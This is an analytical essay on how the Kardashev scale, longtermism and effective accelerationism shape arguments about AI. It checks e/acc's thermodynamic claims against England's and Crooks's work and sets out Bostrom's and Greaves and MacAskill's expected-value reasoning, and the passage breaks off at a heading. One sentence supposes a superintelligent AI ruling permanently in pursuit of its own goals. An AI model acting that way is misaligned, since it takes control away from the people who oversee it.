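# The cosmic future in arguments about AI: accelerationists, the Kardashev scale and longtermists

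## The Kardashev scale, longtermism and effective accelerationism

The Kardashev scale, which came out of astronomy, ranks civilisations by the power they use, from the resources of a planet up to those of a galaxy. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, decades after the scale was devised, wants technology, markets and artificial intelligence to grow as fast as possible. All three now appear together in arguments about AI. Accelerationists and longtermists both consider AI in light of the possibility that civilisation might one day fill a large part of the universe. Accelerationists want to reach that future sooner, while most longtermists would accept a good deal of delay to make sure that civilisation reaches it at all.

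### The Kardashev scale

Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet astrophysicist, published the scale in 1964, in a five-page paper called "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations". The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) was in its early years, and Kardashev wanted to know how strong a signal would have to be for the radio telescopes of the day to detect it from far across the universe. According to Space.com's explainer *The Kardashev scale*, the paper concentrates on that calculation, and the resulting power is also the cut-off for Kardashev's Type II. Energy use mattered because it limits how powerful a signal a civilisation can send. Universe Today similarly describes the paper's aim as advising searchers on which radio frequencies and energies to look for.

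Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types. A Type I civilisation uses about 4 terawatts (4 × 10¹² watts), close to what humanity used at the time. A Type II civilisation harnesses the whole output of its star, for instance with a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of collectors around the star). A Type III civilisation can draw on the energy of a galaxy. Type II uses a hundred trillion times as much power as Type I. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) points out that Kardashev assumed energy use would keep growing steadily and saw no reason for it to slow much. He could therefore take such a jump seriously.

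With gaps that wide, nearly everything of interest to humans happens between two marks. In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan suggested adding decimals. Type 1.0 would be a civilisation using 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 one using 10¹⁷ watts, and so on, with each tenth of a type standing for a tenfold increase. Ćirković (2015), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, quotes Sagan's proposal and turns it into a formula, which in its simplest form is

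K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity today uses roughly 19 terawatts, or 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that number is about 13.28. Subtract 6 and divide by 10, and K comes to about 0.73. (Ćirković's figure for 2012 was 17.7 terawatts and a score of 0.72, so the extra terawatt or so since then has barely moved it.)

The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 0.73 does not mean that humanity has nearly three quarters of the power needed for Type I. Sagan's Type I requires some 500 times more power than humanity uses now. That is equivalent to about 6% of the sunlight that reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere, which Ćirković puts at about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts.

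| Type | Kardashev's figure | By Sagan's formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10¹² W | 10¹⁶ W |
| II | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 10²⁶ W |
| III | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 10³⁶ W |

The two versions set roughly the same thresholds for stars and galaxies but very different ones for planets. By Kardashev's definition, humanity was already at about Type I in 1964. Sagan's threshold for Type I is 2,500 times higher, and anyone who now talks of humanity "reaching Type I" has his version in mind. Like Kardashev, Sagan was still thinking about transmitters, and he counted only watts used "for interstellar communication", a detail that later users dropped.

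Ćirković complains that later use of the scale has obscured its original purpose, which was to give searchers a rule of thumb about what they might find. Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that researchers now often invoke it when they project the future of human civilisation, and they are wary of the assumption of endless growth that comes with it. They built ten self-consistent scenarios for Earth's next thousand years. Four kept growing, but only one of those grew rapidly enough to lead to interstellar expansion. Three held steady without growth, two had collapsed into a stable state, and one swung between growth and collapse. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios, so "one in ten" is not a forecast, but climbing the scale is one of several possible paths.

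Guillaume Verdon, one of the founders of effective accelerationism, describes the movement's aim as climbing the "Kardashev gradient". This turns a tool for finding signals into a measure of progress, a step that nothing in Kardashev's original reasoning supports. A Type II civilisation would be easier to detect than a Type I civilisation, but whether it would be better is a question about values, and its power use has no bearing on that without some further argument.

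### Longtermism and its vocabulary

Longtermists hold that people who will live thousands or millions of years from now matter, that there could be a great many of them, and that present choices can affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. A longtermist choosing between a new hospital and research to prevent a civilisation-ending pandemic would consider everyone who might live afterwards as well as the hospital's patients. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of today's most important decisions. Someone who holds only the weaker view can still think the hospital is sometimes the better choice.

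Much of the argument concerns existential risk, which is the risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct or permanently and drastically lose its potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one. A war that killed a billion people would not be one if the survivors recovered and civilisation went on to do what it could have done without the war. Because the definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "humanity", it leaves open whether human extinction would count as an existential catastrophe if machines carried on.

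Longtermists usually compare risks with benefits using expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. The rule is fairly uncontroversial for everyday choices. But people who would happily use it to price insurance often balk when the numbers are huge, because a one-in-a-million chance of securing a future with a trillion lives counts as a million lives, and nobody can check whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion.

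Views also differ on whose welfare counts. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, including the welfare of people who would not otherwise exist, so a world with 20 billion happy people is better than one with 10 billion equally happy people. On the person-affecting view, we should judge an act by how it affects people who exist now or will exist anyway, so a couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy have made nobody worse off.

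Human extinction is bad on both the person-affecting view and the total view. If everyone died tomorrow, more than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and someone with a person-affecting view can regard that as one of the worst things that could happen. The total view also counts the people who would now never be born. If the universe could hold vast numbers of them, their loss outweighs everything else in the calculation. Longtermists need not hold the total view, since they can care about the distant future for other reasons, such as the quality of life of whoever turns out to live in it. But the argument from the number of possible lives depends heavily on the total view.

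### Astronomical waste and astronomical stakes

A large future could go unrealised in two ways, and writers have used the same term for both. Astronomical waste is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the good lost while the resources of the universe go unused. Stars burn without anyone using their light, so each year of delay loses a little of what a civilisation could have done with it. Astronomical stakes are the much larger loss if civilisation never reaches a vast and good future at all. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, has a topic page on astronomical waste that lists several writers who use the term for the loss from extinction, and suggests keeping the two terms apart.

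The difference matters because the two losses support different policies. Someone who looks only at waste will want to hurry. The EA Forum page acknowledges the appeal of hurrying but argues against it with a short calculation. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if the value still available in it were shrinking by much more than one part in 10 billion each year, and astronomers' observations of its expansion and of its stars burning out seem to fit that estimate. Ten years of delay would then waste about a billionth of the total. If the same ten years carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is a thousandth of the total, a million times larger.

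The 0.1% is illustrative rather than an estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a million before the delay mattered as much as the risk. That part of the argument seems sound to anyone who accepts expected value and thinks the future would be worth having.

The calculation does not show whether slowing down lowers the risk. According to the EA Forum page, most existential risk comes from new technologies, so the effect of speed on risk should be the main consideration. A critic could accept every number but argue that faster progress makes the world safer, perhaps because AI will help to stop pandemics. The same calculation would then favor speed. It also assumes that a delay ends. A pause that led to stagnation that never ended would be a drastic and permanent loss of potential, and so an existential catastrophe by the longtermists' own definition. Accelerationists who fear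 regulation often seem to have something like this in mind, though they seldom put it in these terms.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter. In May 2022 an account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, posted a message headed "Introducing effective accelerationism". Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded Extropic, a hardware company. Others were involved from the start, notably another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord. It is not entirely clear who wrote what first. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), the movement's best-known early statement, credits an "original post" to a third pseudonym, Swarthy.

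The name "effective accelerationism" combines effective altruism and accelerationism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and many longtermists belong to it. Accelerationism is an older body of thought, associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, about how capitalism and technology remake society. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* calls the combination a jab at effective altruism, which the founders of effective accelerationism saw as a source of the fear of AI that was spreading through the technology industry. They call people with that fear "decels", short for decelerationists.

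At first, what e/acc opposed was clearer than what it proposed, and Verdon has admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. In the more ambitious notes of July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord claim that physics favours civilisations that capture more energy, a process they call the "will of the universe", and that free markets advance this process better than central control. They also say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not be human, or even alive in the usual sense, to carry civilisation to the stars.

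The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly supported efforts to align AI with human welfare, and that bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable. They object to setting the pace of AI development out of fear. How much their support for safety work means depends on what they would do if the engineering fell behind the technology.

Well-known investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan took up the label, adding "e/acc" to their online profiles. By 2026 the label had lost much of its appeal. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, an essay published that year on the forum LessWrong, describes the movement as mostly dead and hardly mentioned on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts. According to the essay, this happened because accelerationism became normal, not because anyone refuted it. Once everyone agreed that AI was important, believing so no longer set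 anyone apart. "Dead" is probably too strong, since Verdon debated AI acceleration with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

Meanwhile, accelerationism in a broader sense had reached the White House. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes President Trump's policy as an "accelerationist AI doctrine" and traces much of it to David Sacks. Sacks, an investor and podcast host, was Trump's chief AI adviser for the first year of the term and kept direct access to the president afterwards. Basu summarises the premise as moving fast, clearing away regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the overriding threat. In September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax".

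Basu writes about accelerationists in general, without naming e/acc, and the policy Basu describes does not depend on any claim about thermodynamics or galaxies. A commenter on the LessWrong essay wondered whether e/acc had ever been much more than a demand for a technology sector free to build. If it was not, the movement faded because it won politically. But that victory is not secure. Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* in spring 2026 that accelerationists were slowly losing ground to a populist backlash against AI and would have to moderate.

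So the cosmic argument may have done little to produce the policies. It still matters for judging them, because it is the part of accelerationism that appeals, as longtermism does, to the very distant future. Someone who believes that choices about AI in the next few years will settle what happens across billions of years has a reason to treat almost any ordinary loss as small. A longtermist could use that belief to defend very long delays, or very intrusive controls, for a slight reduction in risk. An accelerationist could use it to defend accepting a real chance of disaster to avoid getting stuck on one planet. Do both sides in fact treat decisions about AI as settling the cosmic future, and how does that affect the risks they are willing to take?

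## The accelerationist case for using more energy

The accelerationist case for climbing the Kardashev scale starts with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends to settle into forms shaped by absorbing and dissipating that energy. In their notes of July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord stretched this hypothesis to cover whole civilisations and concluded that people ought to speed the process up.

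### From driven matter to markets

The argument uses two terms from thermodynamics. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, such as the chemical energy in a tank of petrol. Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. An engine that burns the petrol uses up free energy and produces entropy, and the energy ends up as heat in the air.

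Jezos and bayeslord begin with life. In their account, sunlight supplied the early Earth with free energy, and matter rearranged itself to capture it. Structures that could copy themselves captured more, which makes evolution a special case of the same process. They treat intelligence as a faster way to adapt. A species may need thousands of generations to evolve a better way of finding food, but a clever animal can work one out in an afternoon. They then describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many people, with markets shifting resources towards those that use them well. For that reason, they call capitalism itself a form of intelligence.

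Each stage reaches free energy that the one before could not. Plants live on sunlight, people learned to burn coal, and it took companies and states to build nuclear reactors. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, so the process leads outwards, whether living creatures or machines carry it. Jezos and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Anyone who accepts this has to see the universe as already heading towards a galactic civilisation, which people can only help or hinder. Jezos and bayeslord choose to help by supporting faster work on AI and few regulations, because they think that many competing experiments find better solutions than central planners do.

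The idea is most convincing as a claim about selection, without any appeal to a will of the universe. Anything that keeps itself going needs free energy. Whatever captures more of it can repair itself and grow, and when two such things compete, the one that captures less tends to lose ground. Farmers displaced most foragers, and industrial states conquered many farming ones, without anyone intending the overall result. On this reading, if a society refuses to grow, its neighbours will still grow and will shape the future instead.

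This version of the argument needs no new physics, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It applies only where things compete for the same resources, and even there the competitor that uses the most energy does not always win. Lichens have lasted for hundreds of millions of years on very little energy. The argument also gives no reason to expect that the winner on one planet will ever leave it. Jezos and bayeslord need the thermodynamics to get from the claim that energy helps in a contest to the claim that the universe favours a galactic civilisation.

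Verdon has continued to argue from thermodynamics. In a December 2023 interview, published by the Lex Fridman Podcast as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he cited Jeremy England as his source and said that paths which acquire more free energy and dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely". He pointed out that a person gives off far more heat than a rock of similar mass. He summarized e/acc as the view that the process that produced us is good and that we should keep it going.

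By 2026 Verdon's emphasis had shifted slightly toward persistence. On Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he said that living things become more complex because they have to predict their surroundings to survive. He proposed measuring progress by the capture of free energy rather than by pleasure, and said he was working with people in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's circle to formalize the theory in papers. (Friston's "free energy" is a statistical quantity related to surprise, not thermodynamic free energy, so connecting the two will take a separate argument.) Verdon's July 2025 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pushing compute to the limits of physics*, is mainly about the thermodynamic computers that his company, Extropic, is building.

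### Growth without the physics

Many people who call themselves accelerationists don't rely on any of this. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply that by a thousand. These numbers are on the same scale as Verdon's. Multiplying humanity's present 19 terawatts by a thousand gives 1.9 × 10¹⁶ watts, which scores 1.03 by Sagan's formula, just past Type I. This calculation leaves out the extra energy needed for poorer countries to catch up. Andreessen also wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity".

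Andreessen's reasons, though, are about people. He argues that more energy lets more people live better, that falling prices make everyone richer, and that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out. He thinks the Earth could easily support 50 billion people. He also argues that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths a form of murder. He borrows Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of markets and technology, but insists that it serves people. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the goal was for the machine to become self-aware and engineer its own growth.

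Andreessen discussed the physical version of the argument, including the thermodynamic roots of e/acc, on the Hermitix podcast in Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. But his manifesto does not depend on that version, and neither does the position of its more moderate admirers. For example, *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, endorses the manifesto as a remedy for the pessimism of the 2010s and then sets out its own version of techno-optimism.

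Even opponents of effective accelerationism often leave out the physics. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, summarise it as the belief that everything good comes from growth and that free markets organise a technological society best, which is close to a paraphrase of Andreessen. They worry most about the faith in markets, and they belong to a school of economists who hold that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. Evidence about income and wellbeing could settle much of that disagreement, but England's equations have no bearing on it. If the physics is wrong, Andreessen's argument is unaffected, but Verdon can no longer claim that physics supports his.

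### What England derived

England's work builds on a theorem that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. Imagine a small system whose surroundings stay at a steady temperature, while some outside force pushes it about. The system moves from one arrangement to another and releases heat on the way. Crooks worked out how much likelier that path is than the same path in reverse, like a film running backwards:

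P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat released, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A path that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay that goes through England's equations term by term, illustrates the theorem with billiards. On a table without friction, a film of the balls would look equally plausible played forwards or backwards. On a real table, friction turns the energy of the shot into heat. If the heat amounts to a third of a joule, the odds against the balls rolling back to where they started are a number with more than 10¹⁹ digits.

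Crooks compared single paths. A biologist who counts a thousand bacteria in a dish cannot know where every atom is, and countless arrangements of atoms would give the same count. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) explains how England extended the theorem to such cases by adding up all the arrangements that fit each description and all the paths between them. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, could then ask which of two outcomes is likelier from the same start. A simplified version takes one step of algebra. Apply Crooks's rule to a path from A to B, apply it again to a path from A to C, and divide:

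P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × exp[(Q_B − Q_C) / kT]

The last factor is what excites accelerationists. If everything else is equal, the outcome whose path released more heat is likelier, and exponentially so.

Perunov, Marsland and England also described how this might shape matter. They considered simple systems that have to jump over energy barriers, much as a ball in a hollow needs a kick to reach the next hollow. An arrangement that happens to absorb energy well from an outside force is more likely to get over a barrier. It then sheds that energy as heat, which leaves it without enough to get back. After many such jumps, the system may look designed to absorb energy from that particular force. The system does not need to copy itself for this to happen. They suggest that living things are the most striking cases because copying lets a pattern spread without losing its shape.

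Later work gives the idea some support. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that Kachman, Owen and England simulated a toy chemistry, which came to absorb more work. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) extends the theory to a very simple quantum system, where the best-adapted state is the one with a history of absorbing the most work and then releasing the most heat. It also cites experiments on self-organisation in a wide range of materials and over many timescales. So driven matter can organise itself in this way, and probably does so fairly often.

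The word "history" matters because the theorem counts the heat that a system releases along its whole path. A structure may therefore owe its shape to energy it absorbed in the past and absorb hardly any now. For example, a vibrating metal plate throws sand about until the grains collect in a pattern along the lines where the plate barely moves. The vibration has organised the sand into a form that captures very little energy, whereas Jezos and bayeslord's argument requires matter to end up capturing more.

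### Why the most dissipative future need not be the likeliest

The bracket in the second equation is the main problem for the accelerationist reading. It compares how easily each outcome can return to the starting state, and a high barrier makes both the forward and return paths difficult. Suppose the path to B releases 10 kT more heat than the path to C, which favours B by a factor of 22,000. If a higher barrier also makes the return from B a million times rarer than the return from C, then B is about 45 times less likely than C despite the extra heat.

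*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* makes this objection in words, and describes the link between the equation and dissipative adaptation as "somewhat controversial". A path that absorbs work is likelier than its own reverse, but it need not be likelier than a different path from the same starting point. Verdon seems to move from the first comparison to the second when he says "exponentially more likely". England's full equation also has two further terms, which make the argument harder to sustain. One favours outcomes closer to thermal equilibrium, the state of even temperature in which nothing more happens, and the other depends on how much the dissipation varies from path to path.

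Thermodynamics determines which direction a reaction can go, but not how fast. A log in an open shed has all the oxygen it needs to burn and release a great deal of heat, yet it can sit there for decades. The rate depends on barriers, temperature and whether anybody strikes a match. Predicting whether humanity will build a Dyson sphere in a thousand years, in a billion, or never therefore requires studying engineering and politics, not just the size of the eventual heat release.

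Life may not even increase total energy dissipation. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of removing a tree. The sunlight that had fallen on its leaves would fall on the soil and still turn into heat. The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space whether or not anything lives on it. Forests are darker than bare sand and so absorb somewhat more, but dark rock would absorb about as much. Mercury, which has no life, dissipates about as much solar energy as the Earth, because it is much smaller but also much closer to the Sun, and the two effects roughly cancel.

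An accelerationist could answer that this is only true of planets. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and most of the rest goes into empty space. A Dyson sphere would catch that light and turn it into low-temperature heat, which would produce more entropy. That seems right, and it makes the physical case for Type II stronger than the one for grass. But it shows only that a Dyson sphere is an outcome with a large Q, and how likely that outcome is still depends on the barriers.

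The LessWrong essay also argues that England's equations do not apply to the universe as a whole. They describe systems that receive energy from outside, such as the Earth in sunlight, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. The essay adds that if producing entropy decided the future, the universe would favour throwing matter into black holes over building civilisations. It cites a 2010 inventory in which supermassive black holes hold about 25 orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars. It also compares growing bacteria on a supply of nutrients with dropping the same nutrients into an ordinary stellar black hole, which produces so much more entropy that the bacteria's contribution is negligible.

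According to the essay, England's derivation is correct but depends too much on detail to predict much about life in general. To apply it to a planet, one would first have to work out the planet's chemistry, and the equation would then add little.

### A proposed law of maximum entropy production

The accelerationist claim would follow more directly from a stronger principle, that driven systems take whatever path produces entropy fastest. The theorist Rod Swenson proposed such a law of maximum entropy production in 1989. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) presents laboratory evidence for it and applies it to the Kardashev scale.

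The three physicists at the University of Illinois put silver flakes or nanowires into small glass vials of alcohol and ran a voltage across two needle electrodes. At first the liquid hardly conducted. After some minutes the particles often lined up into a chain between the needles, the resistance fell sharply and current flowed, producing heat and therefore entropy. A resistor in the circuit limited the current, so Han and colleagues could calculate the highest possible rate of entropy production in advance. In single vials of flakes, the final current averaged 96.6% of the maximum.

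They then connected two vials side by side, so that both had the same voltage. In 14 of the 15 runs they list, only one vial ended up with a working chain. Once a chain formed in one vial, the voltage across both fell too low for one to form in the other. At 300 volts, the highest setting, chains formed in both vials and shared the current. The average final current was 97.6% of the maximum. Han and colleagues take this as an example of the law, in which the path that produces entropy most efficiently persists and keeps competing paths from forming.

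The competition is real, but it is weaker evidence than that. The experimenters made the two vials as alike as they could, and chance decided which formed a chain first. To test whether the better dissipater wins, they would have to pit a better one against a worse one. It is also not very surprising that the current came close to the maximum. By Ohm's law, a current at 97.6% of the maximum means only that the silver chain had about a fortieth of the resistor's resistance, and silver conducts very well.

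The experiment is also good evidence that barriers matter. In some nanowire samples, the particles sank to the bottom before they formed a chain. At the same voltage, the time a chain took to form could vary a hundredfold. Han and colleagues fit these times with a formula that includes an energy barrier, and conclude that the tendency to maximise entropy production is probabilistic and may hold only when the driving force is strong enough. They go on to apply a much stronger principle to civilisation.

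Han and colleagues begin their extrapolation from an analogy. As a chain matured, most of the heat came from the resistor rather than the chain. Humans likewise now dissipate far more energy in power plants and data centres than in their own bodies. The researchers infer that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural" for a technological biosphere that lasts. They fit an exponential curve to about two centuries of human energy use, which gives growth of 1.5% a year. If extended, the curve reaches the sunlight falling on the Earth in about 2600, the output of the Sun in about 4100 and that of the galaxy in about 5600.

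That calculation does not depend on the law, since anyone who drew the same line through the same data would get the same dates, whatever they thought about entropy. The dates also conflict with the text, which puts Type II some 3,000 to 10,000 years after Type I, while the curve puts it 1,500 years after. The last date is impossible because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and no civilisation could spread from one star to all of them in 1,500 years. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they left out relativity and that the scenarios are probable at best, which seems inconsistent with their statement that a civilisation which survives its present bottleneck will "inevitably" reach Type I.

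They acknowledge that physicists have not generally accepted the law and that some have published disproofs. Supporters answer that the counterexamples fall outside its scope. The law has had some successes. In the 1970s the climate scientist Garth Paltridge assumed that the atmosphere maximises entropy production and got temperatures roughly like the real ones. But supporters disagree on whether the law concerns a system's final state or the path towards it, and on which system's entropy counts. This makes a large difference in the silver experiment, where entropy production rose to its maximum in the whole circuit but fell almost to zero in the mature chain.

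For civilisations, the law's main difficulty is circularity, because a believer can call whatever rate a system reaches the maximum that circumstances allowed. Han and colleagues see this danger, and chose an electrical circuit because they could calculate its maximum beforehand. Nobody can do that for humanity. If energy use levelled off in 2100 and stayed level for ever, a supporter could still defend the law by saying that politics or a shortage of materials was one of the constraints.

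### The will of the universe and the campaign for it

Even if the physics were sound, accelerationists would have to explain why a law of nature needs a movement to support it. As the LessWrong essay remarks, a person thrown out of an aeroplane does not get to choose whether to obey gravity. Yet Verdon presents the climb up the Kardashev scale both as certain and as a cause that people should support. On Manifold in 2026 he called progress "inevitable" and the ascent of the scale "our destiny". In the same conversation he warned that people who fear AI might set up a world government, take control of the technology and stifle progress until an asteroid wiped everyone out.

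His reply is that people are part of the process and can change its speed. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the laws of physics make a grander future more likely "statistically", and that believing in it makes it more likely still, because believers build it. By the same reasoning, pessimism makes it less likely. This is coherent, since a catalyst does not change which way a reaction can run but can cut the time it takes from centuries to seconds. A movement might do something similar for a civilisation.

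This reply makes the argument about speed, which thermodynamics does not settle, so accelerationists have to argue from benefits and harms like anyone else. It also weakens the case for urgency. If the climb is bound to happen, opponents of AI can only delay it, and by the calculation on the EA Forum, a delay of a few years wastes a negligible share of the future. If opponents could stop it permanently, far more would be at stake, but the climb would not be inevitable.

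Verdon's only reply is that energy use is certain to rise, but it is not certain who will bring that about. "Accelerate or die", as he put it on Manifold, means that those who slow down will give way to those who do not. This is the argument from selection again, and it does not depend on Jeremy England's work or on any law of entropy. It gives each country or company a reason to keep up with its rivals, but no reason to think that they will all be better off for racing. If the race is dangerous, the argument is equally a reason to seek an agreement to slow down together.

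## The longtermist case from astronomical stakes

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed, even though he finds that every second of delay in spreading through space loses an enormous number of potential lives. Accelerationists could use that count to argue for hurrying, without appealing to physics.

### The cost of one second

Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. His larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. With very advanced technology, a civilisation might use each star to power a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations a second. He put the brain's processing power at 10¹⁷ operations a second or less, and assumed that simulating a mind's surroundings would add little. The number of minds that could exist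 at once is then

(10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations a second) / 10¹⁷ operations a second per mind = 10³⁸

If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century lasts about 3 billion seconds, so that is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Bostrom's smaller estimate leaves out digital minds and assumes that 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth, could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives. The estimates are a factor of 10¹⁵ apart, but his point is only that both are huge. He set aside a still larger figure from Milan Ćirković, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it assumed that a civilisation could use everything now lost as entropy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

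These sums seem to imply that technology should progress as fast as possible. Even on the smaller estimate, bringing colonisation forward by one second would add about a hundred times as many lives as there have been in human history. Taken alone, this would give accelerationists a much better argument for speed than the one from thermodynamics.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom then considers the risk that civilisation never spreads at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the timing of colonisation by only years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

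He does not show the working, but a usable future of about a billion years gives that figure. Suppose a civilisation that has spread through space produces value V each year for T years. A delay of d years loses d × V. Raising the chance of reaching that future by Δp gains Δp × T × V. The two are equal when

d = Δp × T

With Δp = 0.01 and T = 1 billion years, d is 10 million years. A usable future of ten billion years would make it 100 million. (The formula treats survival as otherwise nearly certain. If it is in doubt, a delay costs less, and the percentage point is worth a longer one.)

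V cancels out because a larger population increases the losses from delay and from extinction by the same factor. The comparison is therefore the same whether a second's delay loses 10¹³ lives or 10²⁹, and depends only on how long the good future would last. Even if it lasted only 10,000 years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a century's delay. This makes the argument for safety over speed more robust than Bostrom's population estimates, which he needs only to show that the far future outweighs the needs of people alive now.

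Bostrom concludes that utilitarians can replace "maximise expected aggregate utility" with "minimise existential risk". This is close to maxipok, his rule of thumb of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. His conclusion assumes that the value of lives adds up, that welfare counts about the same whenever it occurs, that future lives would be worth living, and that people today can change the risk. He considers the third assumption undemanding because a civilisation able to colonise the supercluster could probably provide at least decent lives. Such a civilisation might still not provide them.

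The assumption that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs matters more than Bostrom suggests. He thinks his conclusion would hold with some discounting of future welfare, but a constant discount of 1% a year would give the whole future the weight of about 100 undiscounted years. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about one year. The usual argument against discounting is that suffering is no less bad because it happens later, and most moral philosophers agree.

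Whether lives add up is more controversial. Someone who judges a world by its average welfare need not be impressed by 10³⁸ extra people. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine 10 billion people with a welfare of 1. Raising them all to 2 does more for the average than adding any number of new people at 1.5. But the average might also have to include everyone who has ever lived, as well as animals and perhaps aliens. If there are N of these others, with average welfare c, then adding n people with welfare w raises the average by

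n(w − c) / (N + n)

While future people are few compared with the creatures that have lived so far, doubling their number roughly doubles the gain in average welfare. So even someone who judges outcomes by average welfare may have to care about how many future people there are, provided those people would be better off than the average creature so far. But no number of them can raise the overall average above their own.

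### The comparison with bednets

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) ask whether society could do more good by spending money on the far future than by helping people now. They define the far future as everything more than about a century away. Their benchmark for helping people now is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

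Greaves and MacAskill argue that some present choices can affect the far future, even though most effects of an action seem to fade or become unpredictable well within a century. The world can settle into persistent states, and these choices affect which one it settles into. Extinction is one such state. Another is rule by a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals or preserves a dictator's ideology. This could last because software can copy itself and need not die.

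They use three figures for the expected number of future lives. The main one, 10²⁴, allows for some chance that people settle other star systems or create digital minds. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes only 10 billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. Their results, in lives saved or the equivalent per $100, are as follows.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
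|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Spending $1 billion would then lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, and each $100 would lower it by at least one in a trillion on average.

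AI safety is the only cause that beats bednets in every column, but it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard data on what AI safety work achieves. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they hit, but on the lowest estimate, detecting them does only about 1/800 as much good as bednets. The argument therefore depends on either a very large future or a guess about AI safety. Their guess about the risk itself was cautious compared with the surveys they cite, which gave medians of around 5%. Their guess about what a billion dollars can do is harder to defend, and depends on the field being short of money. In 2021, the only major foundation focused on these risks was spending under $30 million a year on them.

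Longtermists also risk being confidently wrong. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the distant future by forcibly spreading Christianity, unaware that science would matter more. They answer that people have to act on what they know, and that anyone too unsure to act can pay for research or save money for later. Saving helps only if later generations spend the money well.

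### Thorstad's three mistakes

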